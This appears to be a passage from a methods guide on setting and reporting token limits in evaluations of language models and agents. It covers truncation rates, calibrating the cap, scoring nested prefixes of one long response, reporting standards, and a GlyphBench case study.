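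Agents often have one token limit for each response and another for the whole run. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tests whether agents do worse when they can see a longer menu of tools, with a cap on each response and a budget of 128,000 tokens for the run. Some agents often reached the response cap, so the researchers reran four set-ups with a cap four times as high. Responses were still cut off in the set-ups where truncation had been most common, and the longer menu still lowered scores there by about as much. The paper says that none of these results separates the menu's effect from that of truncation.

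The higher cap made the results more repeatable. Two runs of the same test disagreed on 17.5 percent of conditions at the lower cap and 8.1 percent at the higher one.

### How to find a high enough cap

For single responses, evaluators can usually find a suitable cap by experiment. Verma recommends the following procedure:

1. Set aside a sample of questions that will not count towards the final score.
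2. Run the model on them with a series of caps, recording accuracy, lengths and stop reasons.
3. Choose the smallest cap at which few responses are truncated and accuracy is within a stated distance of its highest level.
4. Confirm the choice on a separate sample.
5. Repeat all this when the model, the prompt, the task or the reasoning mode changes.

The choice of cap depends on how much accuracy an evaluator is willing to lose. In one of Verma's series on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.96 percent with a cap of 512 tokens and 93.25 percent with 1,024, and higher caps did not improve the score. An evaluator who accepts a loss of 2 percentage points could choose 512 tokens, but one who accepts only 1 point needs 1,024.

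Accuracy can mislead when it is reported without the truncation rate. Every response was cut off at Verma's three lowest caps. An evaluator who tried only those caps and looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that it had levelled off near 2 percent.

Runaway generations may keep the truncation rate above zero at any cap. Once raising the cap no longer lowers the rate, the evaluator should check whether the responses that are still cut off are stuck in loops.

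An evaluation should also attribute a difference in results to the cap only if it is larger than the normal difference between two runs at the same cap. Measuring that normal difference requires repeating a run. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, changing the cap made no more difference than repeating the run, so the lower cap was good enough for selecting problems.

### One long run instead of many short ones

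An evaluator can test several caps in one run by generating each response once under the highest cap, then scoring its first 256 tokens, its first 512, and so on. Separate runs would waste computation, because a response under a low cap is just the beginning of the one the model would have written under a higher cap. These beginnings are called nested prefixes because each contains all the shorter ones.

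Let *s(i, b)* be the score of response *i* when the scorer receives only its first *b* tokens, or all of it if it is shorter. For *N* responses, the accuracy at any cap *b* up to the one used is their average score:

Acc(b) = (1/N) × Σ s(i, b)

The evaluator can calculate this for every value of *b*, so there is no need to choose the caps in advance.

In Verma's series, running only the largest cap would have saved about four-fifths of the tokens. With caps of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, responses averaged 235.0, 286.3, 290.4, 290.7 and 293.3 tokens, for a total of about 1,396 tokens per question. The last run used only 293 of these and contained nearly all the same information as the five runs together.

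Using nested prefixes of a single response also ensures that every change in the result comes from the cap. Separate runs can differ for other reasons. Even greedy decoding can give slightly different text from one run to the next, because the way the software groups requests can change the rounding in its calculations. Verma ran the same model on the same problems with a cap of 1,024 tokens in two experiments and got 93.18 percent in one and 93.25 percent in the other. Seven final answers differed between caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but only about three responses had been truncated at the lower cap, so at least some of the differences must have had another cause.

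The evaluator has to save the tokens, or at least each token's position, because cutting the text by character count would give a different result. The scorer also has to treat each prefix exactly as it would treat a truncated response. For a reasoning model, the reasoning trace counts towards the prefix if it would have counted towards the cap.

The same method works for agents if tokens are counted over the whole run. An agent that first succeeds after 7 million tokens would have failed with a budget of 5 million and succeeded with 10 million. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget, as long as the agent doesn't know its budget and the software doesn't change what it does as the budget runs down.

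### What prefixes cannot imitate

Nested prefixes reproduce the effect of a hard cap, but not of a budget stated to the model, because a stated budget can also change the text before the cut. A model asked to answer in 200 tokens may skip the introduction and give the result immediately, while the first 200 tokens of its ordinary answer may contain only the introduction. Scoring that prefix would then underestimate the model's ability to give short answers. To measure performance under a stated budget, the evaluator has to state it and generate new responses.

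An evaluation also needs new responses when the software does something other than stop at the cap. If the software closes an unfinished reasoning trace and asks for an answer, the evaluation can reuse the saved trace up to the cap, but the model has to write a new answer for each cap. If an agent's software retries a call that was cut off, a lower cap changes everything after that call. Diffusion models have to generate a new response for each length.

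Training can make the two kinds of limit harder to distinguish. A model trained under a cap of 4,000 tokens may learn to write short responses even when no prompt mentions a limit. Prefixes of its responses still show correctly how that model performs under different caps, but they don't show how it would have written if it had been trained with a higher cap.

### What to report

Verma asks for four facts about length with every accuracy score: the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap, and the conditions for stopping. How the evaluator counted unfinished responses belongs with them, and agents need a few more details. A full report would give:

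- **The cap**, in tokens, and what counts towards it. Readers need to know whether it covers the reasoning trace, and for agents whether it applies to one response or the whole run. If the prompt mentioned a limit, the report should give the wording.
- **The lengths**, as a median and a high percentile such as the 95th. An average can hide a few very long responses.
- **The truncation rate** for each model, language and condition, since an overall figure can hide a large difference between them.
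- **The stop conditions**, meaning the end tokens and stop strings in use, with the number of responses that each one ended.
- **The treatment of unfinished responses**, such as counting them as wrong or leaving them out, and the number of responses behind each score.
- **The text that was scored**, if the scorer received less than the model wrote.
- **The number of attempts** for each question, and whether results at different caps come from separate runs or from prefixes.

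An evaluation should report how many responses it analyzed from each model, so readers can see when one model has fewer than the others. After removing truncated responses, *LatentMD* had only 3,376 from the smaller Gemini model, but at least 3,676 from every model in its main comparison.

### A study that reported four caps

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to play simple games written in text characters, then tested whether it had improved at other kinds of reasoning. They compared it with the original model and with versions trained on mathematics and on programming. The test had 3,100 problems, with three attempts at each, and they ran it at four token limits.

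| Cap (tokens) | Original model | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 | 21.22% | 23.40% |
| about 8,000 | 44.11% | 53.33% |
| about 16,000 | 54.23% | 62.58% |
| 32,768 | 56.04% | 63.48% |

Someone who tested only at 2,000 tokens would have concluded that training on games helped by about 2 points, but at 8,000 tokens the gain was over 9 points. Which training worked best also depended on the cap. The version trained on mathematics led at the two lower caps, neither version clearly led at 16,000, and the version trained on games led by 1.19 points at 32,768.

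The study reports most of what a reader needs to interpret these figures. It kept truncated responses in the total, and they could count as correct if they already contained a readable answer. At the highest cap, the original model's responses averaged about 12,100 tokens and 22.55 percent were truncated, while those of the version trained on games averaged about 7,700 tokens and 6.54 percent were truncated. Each cap had its own run, so the responses at a lower cap are not shortened copies of those at a higher one.

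The result is strong as a claim about how many tokens each model uses per correct answer. The original model used about 21,600 (12,100 / 0.5604), and the version trained on games used about 12,100.

It is less certain as a claim about ability, because more than a fifth of the original model's responses never finished. The original model would catch up if more tokens turned a third of those responses from wrong to right and the other model gained nothing. That looks unlikely, since raising the cap from 16,000 to 32,768 tokens improved its score by less than 2 points. Many of its unfinished responses may be stuck in loops, and checking how they end would help settle the question. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that the lengths do not show why accuracy improved.

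For each model, the separate runs at the three lower caps required 27,900 more responses. Cutting the responses from the longest run at each lower cap would have given the same curves without the extra responses. The one advantage of separate runs is that a chance result at one cap does not carry over to the next, but comparing the same responses at every cap is usually better for finding out what the cap does.

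### Paying for a higher limit

A high cap on single responses often adds few tokens, as Verma's average lengths show. The evaluator can check this on the calibration sample by measuring the gain in accuracy and the extra tokens used each time the cap is raised.

A high token limit can make agent evaluations expensive. One attempt at each of AISI's 78 security tasks would use at most 195 million tokens with a budget of 2.5 million per attempt, and at most 3.9 billion with a budget of 50 million. The real difference is smaller because an agent can stop once it succeeds, but agents are likely to use the whole budget on the hardest tasks.

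An evaluator can avoid much of this cost by first running every task on a small token budget, then continuing only the unfinished runs on a larger one. Those runs should resume from where they stopped, because restarting them would give the hard tasks extra attempts. If money runs out before the score levels off, the evaluator can still report it as what the model achieved with that many tokens. AISI points out that token prices are falling, so many more people may soon be able to afford a budget that only a laboratory can afford today.
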